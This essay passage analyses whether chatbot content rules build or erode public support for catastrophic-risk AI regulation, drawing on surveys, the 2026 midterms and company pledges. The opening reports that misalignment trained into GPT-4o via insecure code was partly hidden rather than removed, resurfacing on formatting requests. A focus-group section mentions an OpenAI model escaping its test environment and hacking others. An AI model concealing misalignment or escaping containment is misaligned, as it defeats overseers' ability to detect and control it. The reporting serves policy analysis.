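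The results were better when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat replies. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions, and the rate was only 0.41% when the researchers asked for code formatting. That was still ten times the rate on the standard questions, so the later training had removed most of the misalignment but hidden some of it.

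## Do content rules cost or build public support for stricter safety rules?

Content rules could affect severe risks through politics, even if content training never changed how a model behaved. Governments can make developers test their models, report dangerous incidents or delay a launch, but elected governments rarely do this without public support. The critics who called content filters "safety theater" predict that focusing on nudity and slurs will use up that support, by distracting people from catastrophe or by making anyone who talks about safety sound like a censor. People who worry about eroding norms expect content rules to build support, because they think a country that tolerates chatbots harming children will be slower to act on larger dangers, and that safety advocates will need parents' groups as allies.

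### Whether one worry crowds out another

The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

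The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The drop did not reappear in the larger third study.

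Hoes and Gilardi tested a complaint from people concerned about bias and misinformation, who say that talk of extinction distracts from those problems. The safety theater critics think the reverse, that attention to chatbot content such as swearing and erotica distracts from extinction. They could be right even if the first complaint is false, because a vivid harm may draw attention from an abstract one more easily than the other way around. The experiments could help settle this, since one group read only about present harms and the researchers also measured views of existential risk. The data are public, but the paper's main text reports only the effects of the existential headlines. Even a full analysis would be indirect evidence, because the present harms were things like bias and job losses, not swearing or erotica.

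Surveys of individuals also can't show what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume that one AI worry doesn't distract from another. That seems right for voters, who can easily be afraid of two things, but less obviously right for a legislative committee, which can hold only a limited number of hearings a year.

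Present harms do seem better at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write as advocates who want to use everyday concerns to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

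The study's method makes people choose between messages, so it can't show whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. Someone who finds a message about children more compelling than one about extinction may be just as worried about extinction as before. But the study also reports that Google-style search data showed almost no public interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

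A failure involving one teenager's chatbot conversations may have led more people to look up regulation than years of warnings from scientists did, but a single spike in searches is weak evidence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in which liberals and conservatives registered their reactions to a message about AI as they heard it. The message was meant to build credibility by starting with current problems, including harm to children, before introducing catastrophic risks. In the first round, it cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. In the second, it described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and many more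 participants found catastrophe plausible.

Starting with children therefore didn't stop people from taking catastrophe seriously, but it wasn't enough to persuade conservatives either. Engagious gives no sample size, and no group heard about catastrophe alone, so the results can't show whether starting with children helped. Participants supported the proposed regulations, which included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch," whether or not they feared a catastrophe. None of the proposals concerned what a chatbot may say.

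By 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. By then, AI companies had spent years making their chatbots refuse to write erotica and calling it safety. This may have put some people off safety rules, but it didn't stop most of the public from worrying about extinction.

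### The charge that safety means censorship

The critics also predicted that content rules would give safety a bad name, and some people have reacted as they feared. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that Anthropic's safeguards are really a system for enforcing progressive opinions. Its main example is a question Musk has promoted about whether a chatbot would misgender Caitlyn Jenner if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to the article, chatbots respond with a lecture. It also claims that people who warn of extinction provide "intellectual cover for the censorship crowd," because their demands make content moderation look moderate.

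A single article doesn't show that many people accept this argument. Its complaints are also narrower than the critics' original worry. The Dossier objects to how chatbots handle climate, gender, voting and other political subjects, and doesn't mention sex scenes or gore. A company whose chatbot refused to write erotica but answered political questions evenly would give this sort of opponent little to criticize.

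The same grievance has shaped federal policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models can distort their output, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive of these ideologies. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports that companies doing business with the government must remove such agendas from their models. The order gives companies that want federal contracts a financial reason to revisit their content policies.

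It is harder to find evidence that the censorship charge weakened rules on catastrophic risk. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, at its first meeting in October 2026, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force also assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. The administration regards some content rules as indoctrination but is evidently still interested in catastrophic risks such as pathogens.

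Trump has resisted broader regulation, but mostly for reasons unrelated to chatbot content. When the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation in September 2026, he said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. His objection was about economic rivalry, so letting chatbots swear freely and keeping them neutral on gender would not have addressed it.

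Congress is also likely to stay interested in what models say now that Democrats have won control. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes a growing congressional focus on the outputs of leading models. The firm expects lawmakers to ask how companies test their models before release and about testing for bias, especially bias that matches foreign governments' propaganda. The same hearing may cover both subjects.

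### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain has tried something close to the critics' suggestion of calling work on catastrophic risk "security." On 14 February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

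The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change. The government told the UK Parliament that the institute's staff had never focused on free speech or on deciding what counts as discrimination. If so, the institute only dropped the word "safety" from its name, which could have led people to think that they did.

Others suspected a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security.'" One of the critics was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. A new name can win over people who dislike content rules while alienating people who care about bias, and a government that wants stricter AI rules may need the support of both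 groups.

The institute still did some work on content, setting up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images. Britain therefore drew its line between crime and contested speech rather than between catastrophe and content. Few people accuse a government of censorship for trying to stop child abuse images, so the institute could take on that work with little risk to its reputation.

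According to WilmerHale, the former US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how its mission has changed, what testing it now does, and whether changes in staff and leadership have affected its independence. Those questions matter more than the name, because a government could drop the word "safety" either to protect serious testing from a culture war or to make it easier to stop testing, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the name alone.

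### Children as common ground

Safety groups have also campaigned on content issues. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to its organizers in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million. Its first advertisement in Tennessee supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a broader AI bill. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the group planned to ask candidates about both child protection and national security risks in one questionnaire.

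Blackburn's broader bill would place a duty of care on AI developers. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the senator's office, says it would also protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" from exploitation, abuse and censorship. Many conservatives evidently see no contradiction in wanting chatbots to discuss politics more freely and be more careful with children.

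Fox News describes an alliance of conservative groups, known as ABF, that grew out of earlier campaigns for children's online safety and expects to spend at least $10 million in a year. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had criticized OpenAI's erotica plan. These organizations might have had little involvement in AI policy if chatbots had never caused problems for families.

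Allies can also want things that safety advocates don't. Blackburn's bill would set up a national framework to replace what its title calls "regulatory interstate chaos," which could limit states' power to pass their own rules for advanced models. On the left, Demand Progress has fought a proposed ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. When it later criticized new political groups opposed to regulation, it cited reports of Meta's chatbots flirting with children and of ChatGPT's conversations with a suicidal teenager. A general ban on state laws would affect rules on both companion chatbots and dangerous capabilities, so people who care about only one of these have a reason to oppose the ban together.

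The law may also treat content rules and stricter safety rules differently. Representative Guthrie's office (2026), summarizing House Republicans' plans for protecting children online, supports action on chatbots but says that content-based restrictions violate the First Amendment and that courts strike them down. A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities looks less like a restriction on speech, though a company could still challenge it. Prosecutors can also act on chatbots without a new AI law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, using a consumer-protection approach that New Mexico had tried against Meta. They could win without proving anything about catastrophic risk.

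### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in which AI was a prominent issue. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties raised three concerns about AI: lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Groups that favor AI regulation also did well. The question is whether anger about chatbots helped those groups.

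Chatbot content was probably a minor theme in campaign advertising. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democratic campaigns used such messages more than four times as often as Republican ones. Most linked the industry or its data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and protecting children was one of several less common themes. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, so it had a reason to want a large total. It may also have missed some advertisements about chatbots, because its listed search phrases included "data center" and "kids online" but not "chatbot."

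Polls on AI's importance seem to contradict each other. The table shows two polls that *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported before the vote, and an exit poll from *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026).

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | The most important issue in deciding your vote | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centers |
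| Reuters/Ipsos | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in voting for Congress | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

All three can be right. A voter whose main concern is the economy may still count a data center's effect on the electricity bill as a major factor. But none of these questions separates chatbots from the rest of AI, and the exit poll combines AI with data centers, which were plainly unpopular. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) notes that voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also gives data centers the main role.

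The results for political groups are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future, a fund opposed to strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by such funds lost, and that Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so many of those candidates would have lost anyway.

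Some campaigns warned about catastrophe directly. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano saying that AI might cause human extinction. If content issues had discredited such warnings, a campaign would probably not have paid for one. Florida's attorney general advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI. Voters could hear both messages in the same season, and there is no sign that either weakened the other.

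Hashim thinks the elections made strong legislation on advanced models much more likely, including mandatory testing and approval, although Trump would still have to sign it. Later in November, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the federal FRONTIER Act that covers the danger of AI improving itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) connects the rising alarm of those weeks to a report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. By then, much of the support for stricter rules came from evidence of severe risk and did not depend on concerns about chatbots.

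Popular measures could still crowd out stricter safety rules in the new Congress. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide, because many different kinds of Democrat won and voters will judge them in 2028 on whether AI policy has improved daily life. Voters might notice lower electricity bills or safer chatbots for teenagers, but not a successful inspection of an AI laboratory, since its best result is that nothing goes wrong. A party under that pressure might pass the popular measures first and run out of time for the others. One way to check is to see whether the lawmakers who sponsor bills on children and chatbots also sponsor bills on catastrophic risk, and which ones they push to a vote.

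### Weaker pledges and what came before them

If the norm-erosion argument is right, we should find that the four leading developers that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause relaxed their content rules first.

OpenAI fits the predicted order best. It committed to intellectual freedom in the Model Spec in February 2025, and in April it stopped tracking persuasion under its catastrophic-risk policy. But OpenAI was probably working on both changes at once, since both documents are long and the revisions came about two months apart, and nothing public shows managers citing the first change to justify the second. OpenAI's later decisions fit less well, since it shelved adult mode and, months later, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

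Other companies don't clearly follow the pattern. xAI published its first catastrophic-risk policy a month after Grok's Hitler posts. Meta's work on severe risks improved after its alleged leniency toward romantic chats with minors, but it also weakened its pledge to pause. Anthropic, which is not known for being permissive about erotica or insults, weakened its pledge too.

Competition explains these changes more simply, especially where a pledge now depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without it. If a third developer that made no promise releases such a model, the other two can drop the safeguard without breaking their word, and the least careful company has set the standard for all three. Norms have then eroded through competition between companies rather than inside any one of them,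 regardless of which ones let their chatbots write sex scenes.

Such conditions can reasonably be defended, because a careful company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence while its rivals carry on, leaving the world no safer. Safety researchers argued about this in October 2026, in remarks that Hashim and colleagues collected. Daniel Kokotajlo welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow down but complained that Amodei seemed unwilling to do it unilaterally. Geoffrey Irving conceded that a company's unilateral pause couldn't hold for long, but called it the right first step.

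If companies will hold back only when their rivals do, public support for legislation matters more than it did when they promised to stop on their own, because a law can restrain a reckless company whose actions would otherwise free the others from their pledges.
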